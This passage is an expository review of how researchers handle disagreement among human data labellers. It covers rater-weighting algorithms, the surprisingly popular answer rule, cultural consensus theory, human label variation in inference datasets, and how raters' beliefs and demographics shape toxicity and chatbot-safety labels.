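If the average error rate is 20%, a rater who is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with the others on 26% of questions, and one who is wrong 40% of the time disagrees on 44%. Disagreement rates can therefore identify inaccurate raters without an answer key. But if the average error rate is above 50%, more accurate raters disagree with the others more often, so they appear less accurate.

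The independence assumption also fails if raters read some texts in consistently different ways. Suppose five people label 20 comments as offensive or not. They all agree on 14 comments and mark half of those as offensive. The other six contain friendly insults, which three raters always mark as offensive and two always mark as harmless. Measured against the majority labels, the three are 100% accurate and the two are 70% accurate.

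Suppose the researcher caps accuracy at 95% to avoid infinite weights. Each of the three raters then has a weight of 2.94, and each of the two has 0.85. The pair's share of the total weight drops from 40% to 16%. The algorithm also turns a 3–2 split on a friendly insult into a probability of more than 99.9% that the comment is offensive, which is far too high.

The pair also lose influence over other comments. If one of the three sides with them on a new comment, they have three of the five votes but still lose the weighted vote, by 4.6 to 5.9. The estimated accuracies also depend partly on who else is on the panel. If the researcher had replaced one of the three with somebody who reads friendly insults as the pair do, all six labels would have flipped. The pair would then have been 100% accurate, and the remaining two from the other side 70% accurate, without any of the four changing their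 minds.

Ivey and colleagues found the same problem in a larger simulation. It had 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and five raters labeled each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of items, the plain vote, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two other methods continued to recover the larger group's view but became worse at recovering the smaller group's. MACE's estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values. The correlation was 0.81 for NUTMEG, which extends MACE by estimating a separate label for each group.

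NUTMEG assumes that each group has one correct label per item. It requires each rater's group membership and enough raters from each group. With five labels per item, it recovered a group's view 92% of the time when the group made up 30% of raters. For a group making up 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. On real data, it improved predictions of how different groups rated politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think the disagreement about offensiveness did not follow the demographic groups they used.

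### Answers that are more popular than people expect

An outvoted rater may also know something the others don't. If a comment contains a slur that only members of one forum recognise, the raters who recognise it will probably lose the vote. In an interview for Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes this as a difference between widely known evidence and evidence "concentrated in small groups".

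Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person to answer a question and to predict what percentage of other people will give each answer. The researcher averages the predictions and picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that got more votes than predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Some know the capital is Harrisburg. The people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

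To see why this might work in general, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is true. A person who thinks there is a 70% chance that Philadelphia is the capital should predict 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% yes votes. Anyone who is uncertain will predict between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual figure is 60%, and "yes" gets fewer votes than the average prediction. Prelec and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers and ideal reasoners like these, people always underestimate the vote for the correct answer unless everybody votes for it. They also prove that no method can reliably find the correct answer from votes and confidence ratings alone, even with ideal reasoners.

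With real respondents, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little useful information. The studies also included dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions and art professionals judging prices. Faced with an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote in effect counted that shared knowledge once per person. The rule removed this bias by accepting a high price when it received about 25% of the votes.

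People can manipulate the rule by understating how much support they expect for the answer they want to win. Prelec's earlier "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) is a scoring system meant to prevent this. It rewards people for accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. If 40% answer "no" when people predicted 20%, "no" scores ln(40/20), or 0.69, and "yes" scores ln(60/80), or −0.29. Under the theory's assumptions, people maximise their expected score by answering honestly.

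Neither method can make up for evidence that misleads everyone, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest using the rule for judgments of artistic merit, but the proof assumes that one answer is correct. If 40% of readers find a joke offensive and people expected only 20% to, "offensive" is surprisingly popular, but that may only mean that readers misjudged one another's taste.

### Testing for a single answer key

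Cultural consensus theory checks whether a shared set of answers is plausible before trying to recover it. Anthropologists developed it for interviews in which they knew neither the answers nor how much each person knew. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, make three assumptions: one answer key applies to everybody, people answer independently given that key, and each person has the same competence on every question. Competence, D, is the probability of knowing an answer without having to guess. For a true–false question, two people i and j should match with probability

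M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2.

The researcher finds the proportion of questions, M, on which each pair of people gave the same answer, and calculates 2M − 1, which estimates the product of their competences. For example, two students who gave the same answer to 34 of 40 questions have M = 0.85, so the estimated product is 0.70. Estimating each person's competence separately takes at least three people, because one pair gives only the product. The researcher then uses Bayes' rule to weight the answers by competence and infer the answer key.

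Between these steps, Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to test whether there is only one answer key. If there is, one competence score per rater should explain nearly all of the pattern in the matches. Factor analysis splits that pattern into separate components, or factors. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and every rater should have a positive value on it.

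They tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true–false questions. The first factor was five times as large as the second, and the estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method got 39 of the 40 answers right. Its one error was to mark as true that the star of the film *Spartacus* was Burton, as most of the students believed. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, it still got 37 right.

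Romney and colleagues then analyzed interviews from Guatemala about 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second only 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. They looked for a separate shared view among the other 12 but found no single answer key there either, although a vote would still have produced a list of "cold" diseases.

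A similar check would raise doubts about the example of the five raters and the friendly insults. Each of the three raters in the majority matches each of the two in the minority on 14 of 20 comments, so the product of their competences is 0.4. The three always match one another, which gives them a competence of 1 and the other two a competence of 0.4. But two people with a competence of 0.4 should match on only 58% of comments, and these two match on all 20, so their disagreement with the majority is too consistent to be guesswork.

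A shared belief can pass the test and still be false, as the *Spartacus* error shows. The test can also miss disagreement on a few items. If the five raters had split over two comments instead of six, the first factor would have been about nine times as large as the second (counting each rater as matching themselves perfectly), a higher ratio than the students' quiz produced. Romney and colleagues advise against putting much faith in the inferred answer to any particular question, because they had no way to prove that the question belonged with the others.

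## Telling rater error from legitimate differences in reading

Weighting methods treat a rater who often disagrees with the others as less accurate. Whether that is fair depends on why the rater disagrees, which a researcher can't tell from the votes alone. Suppose five raters mark whether the bills in a set of news reports have passed, and they split 3–2 on one report. Two of them may have skimmed it and missed the word "not". The bill may have passed only one chamber, and the codebook may have no rule for whether that counts. Or the only relevant wording may be that lawmakers "approved the plan", which could mean the bill or a budget outline. The researcher should correct the mistaken labels if raters misread the report and add a rule to the codebook if one was missing, but keeping both labels may be right if the report is ambiguous.

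Other disagreements recur between the same raters across items. In the earlier example of friendly insults, two of the five raters marked every such comment as harmless. They had read the comments correctly but drew the line between harmless and offensive in a different place from the other three.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between raters that are plausible rather than mistaken. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the two views can't both hold. For example, a person asked whether everything is OK might reply that they're just mad at their agent. One rater could read this as a no, and another as a yes with a minor complaint. Plank accepts that raters also make errors, such as lapses of attention, and calls for more work on separating errors from variation.

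Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that attempts to separate rater error from legitimate differences can easily become circular. Researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then treat the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective. Avoiding this circularity requires some evidence besides the raters' votes.

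### Disagreement that more raters don't remove

Researchers have looked for such evidence mostly in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers assumed that the first sentence was true and used a slider to rate how likely the second was, from definitely false to definitely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose answers correlated unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who had given too few usable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's answers, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

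In one study, researchers reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a sentence pair would form one bell curve around the true answer, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. The second model rarely predicted the held-out ratings worse and sometimes predicted them better, so the extra clusters it found were not accidents of one sample of workers. Most pairs had one cluster, but for 20% of all pairs, a second cluster made up more than a fifth of the ratings. One such split was about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and another was about whether a person who "confesses" something must really have done it.

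A second cluster that reappears among other workers rules out random slips, but it doesn't show that both readings are legitimate, because many people can make the same mistake. Workers may also have used the slider differently, with some keeping the left half for contradictions and others using it for anything unlikely. Rescaling reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. The swatting example is more convincing than the statistics because a reader can see what each group had in mind.

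Missing context could also explain disagreement, since workers who see only two short sentences have to imagine the rest. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 300 pairs of related words, which workers judged alone, in a sentence, or with a full paragraph before the second sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, workers shown only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought picnicking was ruled out and a smaller group still thought it was possible. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could itself increase the variance. Tiredness explains separate clusters of ratings less well, but the evidence for clusters grew only between words and sentences, not between sentences and paragraphs.

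Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of context in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. The first sentence of each pair in Bowman's inference dataset is a photo caption, so the original photograph can replace it. Five people judged each of 225 pairs labeled "neutral", first with the caption and later with the photograph, for a total of 2,250 judgments. They gave a one-sentence reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6 with each judgment.

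Disagreement, measured by entropy, averaged 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photographs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Entropy is 0 when all five raters agree, 0.72 for a 4–1 split and 1.52 for a 2–2–1 split. With photographs, disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85. For example, under the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five raters marked "A hunter is posing with his dog" as neutral. With the photograph, two still chose neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting and not posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting.

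Raters on split items were fairly sure of themselves. Their average confidence was 4.7 on items with a 3–2 split over the caption, against 5.4 on unanimous ones. This is hard to square with guessing, though someone who has misunderstood the instructions can be confident too. The study has limits of its own: it covers only pairs that were originally neutral, most of the 21 raters weren't native English speakers, and three were authors of the paper. (The main findings held without the authors' answers.)

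Collecting more labels per item measures the split more precisely but doesn't explain it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They found high disagreement on many items, and the models of the time were almost always right where people agreed but barely beat random guessing where they didn't. The items were ones on which the original raters had not agreed well, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *VariErr NLI*, so the dataset can't show how common disagreement is in general. On one item, 72 people chose entailment, 25 neutral and 3 contradiction, but the counts don't show whether those three misclicked or noticed something that the other 97 missed.

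### Raters who check their own labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for errors by having raters review their own and each other's explanations. Four raters, three master's students in computational linguistics and a co-author, labeled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a sentence explaining each choice, producing 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same raters read all the explanations for each item, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

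The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it accepted their own explanation for it in the second round. Raters accepted 1,712 of their explanations and rejected or were unsure about the other 221. Counting each label once per item, removing the errors cut the total from 878 labels to 749, and the average from 1.76 per item to 1.50. About one label in seven was an error by this definition, but raters stood by more than one label on many items. Contradiction, the label with three votes out of 100, was one of the errors.

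Some of these were errors. One item was about Jesuits who had made little effort to convert people in Asia. A rater marked it as both contradiction and entailment, and explained the entailment label by writing that "the speaker does not understand". All four raters rejected this explanation, which probably belonged to a different item, since this one has no speaker.

Other cases are less clear. One text said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and raters had to decide whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater chose contradiction because the text said 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected that explanation. Two of the other three accepted it. Since raters saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, some may have changed their minds because of a better argument, or because they were outnumbered. A rater could also reject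 a badly worded explanation and still think the label was correct. Conversely, a rater who consistently misunderstands the task will make a mistake and then approve it.

Even so, this is better evidence than counting votes. The team ranked all 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them. Among the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection of the same size. Deleting those 100 labels would therefore mostly remove readings, 65 in all, that at least one rater still defended a month or more later. Ranking the labels by how many of the other raters had accepted their explanations found more errors, with 47 in the top 100.

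### One truth per item or one per rater

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the causes of disagreement into a single equation. They started from a model common in psychology and survey research, in which an answer is a true value plus an error, and divided the error into three parts:

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Y is the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t, and μⱼ is the item's true label. βⱼ is how hard the item is for everybody. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard because the grammar doesn't settle whether the bird or the cage can talk. ρᵢ is the effect of the rater's own lasting tendencies, as when someone without medical knowledge keeps getting a claim about vitamin D wrong. σᵢⱼₜ is the effect of anything particular to that occasion, such as tiredness.

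Because a label like "contradiction" isn't a number, the sum represents the rater's tendency to choose the correct label, and a logistic curve converts it into a probability. For example, a sum of 2 means that the rater is right 88% of the time. If a harder item lowers the sum by 1, this drops to 73%, and if the rater's carelessness lowers it by another 1, it drops to 50%. Dawid and Skene's algorithm also estimates each rater's tendencies, but it is meant to recover the correct answer, while Chew's team wants to know where the disagreement comes from.

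This version of the equation has one true label per item. To allow for human label variation, Chew and colleagues give each rater a separate truth:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared reading, and δᵢⱼ is rater i's stable departure from it. In one of their illustrations, two people judge the sentence "You're being ridiculous" on two occasions. One calls it offensive both times, the other inoffensive both times, and both stand by their answers. Their δ values differ, and neither has made an error. With "Oh, that's just perfect", each person's answer changes between occasions, so the sentence is ambiguous even to a single reader. If each rater labels an item only once, a researcher can't separate δ from σ, because an unusual label could reflect a settled view or a moment of distraction.

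Chew and colleagues applied the framework to the VariErr data. They first treated departures from a consensus label as errors, and found that the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. But they counted an item as ambiguous if raters had accepted more than one label for it, which nearly guarantees that somebody chose a label other than the consensus. They then counted a label as an error if the rater later rejected their own explanation for it. Some raters made such errors much more often than others, while the item made almost no difference. The raters may have had different standards, or some may have been more careless in the first round. The result can't show that each rater has a separate truth, because Chew and colleagues assumed this when they defined error that way.

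Their main diagnostic avoids choosing a definition of error. It uses every judgment from the second round and asks what predicts whether one rater, the judge, will accept an explanation written by another, the labeller (who is sometimes the same person):

log-odds of acceptance = α + labellerᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

The constant α sets the typical acceptance rate, about 90% here. Each labeller, judge and item has an adjustment that moves the rate up or down. Each combination of labeller and judge has one too, in case one person finds another's reasoning especially convincing. The standard deviation of each source's adjustments shows how much that source matters. The last column gives the acceptance rates for cases one standard deviation below and above the typical one.

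| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Acceptance rate, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 76% to 97% |
| Item | 0.97 | 78% to 96% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.48 | 86% to 94% |
| Labeller | 0.13 | 89% to 92% |

Chew and colleagues describe two ideal cases. If every item has a single truth, the variance due to items should be much larger than the other three variances. If each labeller has a separate truth, the variances due to labellers and pairs should be much larger than the variance due to items. They conclude that the VariErr data are closer to the second case.

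Their own criterion doesn't support this. Squaring the standard deviations gives a variance of about 0.25 for labellers and pairs together and 0.94 for items, the reverse of the pattern they give for separate truths. The pattern for a single truth doesn't fit either, because judges vary more than items do. The result is mixed, as they say it will be for most real tasks.

The data look individual because the figure for judges is large, and Chew and colleagues do mention judges when they describe that case in words. But a judge's adjustment applies to every item and every labeller. It shows that some people say "makes sense" more readily than others, which could happen even if all four read every sentence the same way. The pair term is better evidence of shared readings, but it is fairly small. It also includes the four cases in which a rater judged their own explanations, so part of it may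 come from raters being more generous to themselves.

These results rest on four raters, 16 pairs, and items that Nie's team had selected for disagreement. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two raters may agree because they had the same training or share a shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences. Raters may also side with others at their level of expertise. Chew and colleagues describe the diagnostic as evidence of human label variation, not proof.

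### Whether a better task would remove the disagreement

In *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) take nearly the opposite view to Plank's. They think disagreement is a sign of a badly designed or badly described task, unless the researcher set out to collect different viewpoints. They argue that raters should end up in complete agreement when their labels are to serve as ground truth.

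Oortwijn and colleagues point out that many questions are incomplete as asked. A car and a bicycle are similar if "similar" means belonging to the same broad category, but not if it means being nearly interchangeable, like a mug and a cup. Raters in an earlier study had to say whether "missiles explode" is true of some, most or all missiles, and gave all three answers. Some missiles have exploded, while most or all could. The spread of answers to such a question reflects a fault in the question. Oortwijn and colleagues would state the intended sense in the codebook.

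In their procedure, raters first agree on definitions of the key concepts. They then label separately, compare answers and trace each disagreement to a cause: unclear instructions, unequal knowledge of the subject, inconsistency, a different interpretation of the text, or a simple mistake. If the instructions were at fault, the team revises them and may have to relabel everything, including items on which raters had agreed. The codebook can include an "ambiguous" label for texts that really have two meanings, as long as raters explain what makes the text unclear.

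In one trial, three raters scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine on how much each revealed about his theory of knowledge. Their kappa was about 0.65 at first and 1 after discussion. One rater had given a paragraph the top score, assuming that Quine was defending a view the text called "straightforward". The other two persuaded this rater that this wasn't clear from the text. A majority vote would have given the same label without showing why the raters had disagreed.

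A kappa of 1 is less impressive here, though, because the raters kept discussing until they agreed. Another group, with a different person doing most of the persuading, might have agreed on different labels. A stronger test would be to give the finished codebook to new raters and measure how well they agree without talking to one another.

The second trial had raters check the stated methods of articles in a philosophy journal. Kappa was about 0.71 overall but only 0.45 for two questions about "wide-scope" historical claims, where the task was unclear because the team hadn't defined the term in advance. Over the whole trial, however, the team attributed only 21% of disagreements to unclear instructions or an unclear task. It attributed 62% to inconsistent raters, 10% to unequal expertise, 7% to simple mistakes and none to different interpretations of a text. So most of the disagreement was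 error, as Oortwijn and colleagues would expect, but most of that error came from the raters rather than the codebook. The trial is also weak evidence about the kinds of task that Plank has in mind, because whether an article states its criteria for choosing sources is closer to a factual question than whether a comment is toxic.

In *Taming our wild data*, a review of research on texts and conversations, Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024) report that disagreement can survive long training, a tested codebook, few categories and expert raters. In one study they describe, raters identified how clauses relate to each other, and agreement fell from above 90% with four broad categories to 60–72% with narrower ones and 39–53% with the narrowest. Merging categories would have raised agreement, but it would have meant giving up some of the research questions. They also warn that raters who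 looked for phrases like "yeah right" could agree very closely on which texts are sarcastic, but would probably miss many other instances of sarcasm.

The two sides disagree more about what the label is for than about language. Oortwijn and colleagues are right that a codebook can usually specify a sense of "missiles explode", and it should if the label is meant to record whether missiles have exploded. But a researcher who wants to know how people understand the bare sentence can't find out if the codebook tells them how to read it. The same choice comes up in natural language inference. Under the usual definition, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski discuss, one sentence implies another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. The label should then record how people read the sentences, which is why Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately gave their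 raters only light instructions. When readers divide evenly, there may be no typical inference.

Riedler's team gave raters a stricter definition, under which entailment means "definitely true". In one item, a dog plays with a football, and raters decide whether the dog is happy. Two of the five chose entailment for both the caption and the photograph, because a playing dog is most likely happy. That inference is sensible in everyday life but doesn't meet the "definitely true" standard, so their label looks like an error under these instructions. It would be a reasonable answer under Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's instructions.

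The distinction that Röttger and colleagues draw between descriptive and prescriptive instructions matters in practice because it determines what counts as rater error. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own views, so they can be wrong only by misreading the text or misreporting their reaction. Under prescriptive instructions, all raters are meant to apply one rule, so a rater who follows a personal view instead has made a mistake, however reasonable that view is.

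In the experiment on hateful posts, kappa was 0.15 with a short definition and 0.78 with detailed guidelines. This is good evidence that instructions can remove disagreement, and Oortwijn and colleagues could cite it to argue that most disagreement about criteria comes from missing instructions. But other raters in the experiment reported their personal feelings about the same posts, and the guidelines don't make those reports false. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers explicitly choose one kind of instruction and document the choice. Without that documentation, later users of the dataset can't tell whether a 3–2 split contains two errors or none.

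### Three checks on a disagreement

A researcher whose raters disagree can start by having them label some items again after a delay, without seeing their earlier answers or anyone else's. If a rater slips at random on 10% of items, the chance of slipping on the same item both times is 1%. So if the two raters who called six friendly insults harmless do so again a month later, carelessness is a very unlikely explanation. If a rater's answer to one item keeps changing but their other answers are steady, the text is probably ambiguous. VariErr's second round wasn't quite a blind relabelling, because raters saw everyone's explanations and never chose a label afresh. Relabelling blind before showing the explanations would let the researcher tell a change of mind from a slip.

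Stable answers may still rest on a misunderstanding, so the researcher also needs the raters' reasons. One of the two raters might write that the people in the comments are obviously friends, and the other that the comments contain no swear words. The first has a different view of friendly insults, but the second seems to think that "offensive" means "contains swearing", a misreading that the codebook should correct. It is best to ask the raters themselves for reasons while they label, because a reason given later may not be the one behind the label.

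If the codebook contains several rules, raters can also record which one they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two raters cite different rules for the same comment, the rules probably conflict. If they cite the same rule but choose different labels, the disagreement comes from the rule's wording or from how they read the comment.

Reasons can also reveal differences where the labels agree. Riedler and colleagues compared each rater's reasons for the caption and the photograph on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. Raters kept both their label and their reason in 234 cases, but kept the label and gave a different reason in another 157. Collecting and judging reasons takes a lot of time, however. Each VariErr rater spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items and another 15 judging the explanations, or roughly 20 minutes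 per item for the four raters combined. Most projects could do this only for a sample of their items.

The remaining check is to revise the codebook and see whether disagreement falls. The original raters may agree more the second time because they have talked, so it's safer to recruit new raters and randomly assign half to the old codebook and half to the new one. If the two groups disagree equally often, the revision didn't address the cause. If disagreement is much lower with the new codebook, the new instructions reduced it, but the researcher still has to work out what the new labels measure.

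Suppose the new codebook says that an insult between friends doesn't count as offensive, and all the new raters mark the six comments as harmless. That is the right result for a platform that wants its moderators to follow this rule. If the dataset was meant to record how readers react, the new labels are less accurate than the old 3–2 split, because the readers who took offence at those comments would still do so.

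## Subjective features and the choice of raters

Features such as offensiveness, humour and helpfulness are subjective when they depend on how readers respond to a text. A two-line answer to a programming question may be all an experienced programmer needs but useless to a beginner, so it makes little sense to ask whether the answer is helpful without saying for whom.

Raters also tend to agree less about such features. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, compared people's answers to five questions about the same 300 TikTok posts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political, but only 0.48 for whether it was intolerant and 0.38 for whether it was the kind of entertainment that encourages reflection.

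### A comment that offends the people it targets

Suppose a comment mocks a minority that makes up 10% of a country's population. It offends 90% of that group and 20% of everyone else, so the share of the whole population that it offends is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

If the label should record what most people in the country think, "not offensive" is correct. A large representative sample would almost always produce that label, and even a random panel of five would produce it about 87% of the time, which is the chance that at most two members are offended.

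If the label is supposed to record what most of the targeted group think, the same panel is wrong 87% of the time. This happens even though every rater has read the comment correctly and voted carefully, because the group is a small part of the population. Among random panels of five, 59% include no members of the group and fewer than 1% include three or more. Adding raters makes the error more likely. A random panel of 51 would choose "not offensive" more than 99.9% of the time, because a larger panel more reliably reflects the view of the whole population.

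| Who is on the panel of five | Chance that a member is offended | Chance that the panel's label is "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the population | 27% | 13% |
| Only members of the targeted group | 90% | 99% |
| Only people outside the group | 20% | 6% |

Publishing the 27% instead of the winning label helps less than one might expect. A comment that offends 27% of every group would produce the same figure, although nobody would describe the two comments in the same way. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which raters were offended. (Whether the targeted group's judgment also settles that the comment is wrong is a separate question, about normative features.)

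### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

The numbers in this example are invented, and real groups rarely differ so sharply. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no prejudice. The raters then answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

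On the prejudiced posts, Black raters gave an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The ratings were more strongly related to raters' beliefs than to their race. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (r = −0.51), and these scores account for about a quarter of the variation between raters. More conservative raters also found the posts less offensive (r = −0.37).

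Part of the result for racist beliefs follows almost by definition. The scale measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal. Someone who agrees with a statement is unlikely to call it racist. Even so, a researcher who recruits five raters without asking about their beliefs could get quite different labels by recruiting a different five.

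Which rater traits mattered also depended on the text. Raters with traditional values found the swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Sap and colleagues expected white raters to rate the posts in African American English as more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. So no single way of balancing a panel would suit all of what researchers call toxic language.

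A follow-up study was closer to ordinary labelling, with 571 posts and six raters per post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Raters with more racist beliefs again rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, though the association was weaker. The study also compared the ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that the detector's scores reflect one group's views more than the other's.

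### Ratings of chatbot safety

Google researchers ran a series of studies in which a large and varied group of people judged whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The conversations came from users who had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) covers 990 of these conversations, each rated by 40 people in the United States and India.

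On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split nearly evenly, with between 15 and 25 votes on each side. If readers are evenly divided, a panel of five is equally likely to choose either label. If they divide 25 to 15, a panel of five will side with the minority about 28% of the time. Unanimous labels from small panels are not much more reliable, since three raters drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree a quarter of the time.

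Some raters' own answers changed over time, so not all of that division reflects settled differences of opinion. Nineteen raters took part twice, four months apart. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers, and one of those 11 changed 3,199. Raters answered 25 questions about each conversation, so they had many chances to be inconsistent, but 3,199 would be 13% of the answers even if that rater had seen all 990 conversations twice.

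These conversations became part of DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. The team added 350 conversations and recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race. Every rater judged all 350. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

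A trust and safety expert also labeled each of the 350 conversations. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of them. Only the expert chose "unsafe" on 30%, and only the crowd did on 4%. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels may follow company policy more closely, while the crowd's labels are better evidence of how a varied set of American readers reacts. The 34% should therefore not be read as the crowd's error rate.

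*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses both sets together and gives an example of how much the choice of raters can matter. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies "Great!" and promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 white raters.

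The panel was unusually diverse, so Black raters were not outvoted here. But at the same rates, only 43% of a pool that was four-fifths white and one-fifth Black would have called the reply unsafe. A panel of five white raters would have labeled it unsafe about 25% of the time, and one of five Black raters more than 80%.

That conversation is not typical of the whole dataset. Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 101,000 ratings from 252 people, allowing for differences in how strict raters are and how bad conversations are. With other characteristics held constant, they found no clear difference between most racial groups. There was an 89% chance that men and women differed at all, but only a 38% chance that the difference was large. Age had a clearer effect, although the paper's text and one chart caption contradict each other about its direction.

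The team puts more weight on combinations of traits. East Asian women, for example, were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to give an answer other than "safe". These estimates are based on few people, with only 24 men and women in the East Asian category. Adding the combinations to the model raised the variation explained by its measured characteristics only from 28.1% to 29.7%, and part of that comes from the phase of the study in which the ratings were collected.

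Homan's team removed 31 raters from the data as unreliable. One warning sign was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. Since careful raters with minority views also disagree often, the team checked flagged raters' answers by hand before removing anyone.

### Group averages and individual raters

Two groups can differ on average even when group membership is a weak predictor of how any one person will respond. If 60% of women and 40% of men find a joke offensive, a guess based on a person's gender is right only 60% of the time. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

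*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership helps predict toxicity labels. It extended a design from *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), in which one language model processes each comment and a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that rater's labels, predicts the label that rater would give. It added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, it also assigned raters to random groups of the same sizes.

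With 5,002 raters and 22,360 comments, the real groups did no better than the random ones. For women's labels, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 62.25 with real gender groups, 62.41 with random groups and 62.23 with no groups. But the model had already learned from each rater's own labels, so the experiment shows only that demographics didn't improve predictions beyond what those labels provided. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and group membership might help more with comments about the groups themselves.

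In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can use demographics to predict the labels of people it has never seen. They trained Llama 3, an open-weight language model, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment from 2,614 Americans. Some versions of the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education with each text, and others received the rater's ID number.

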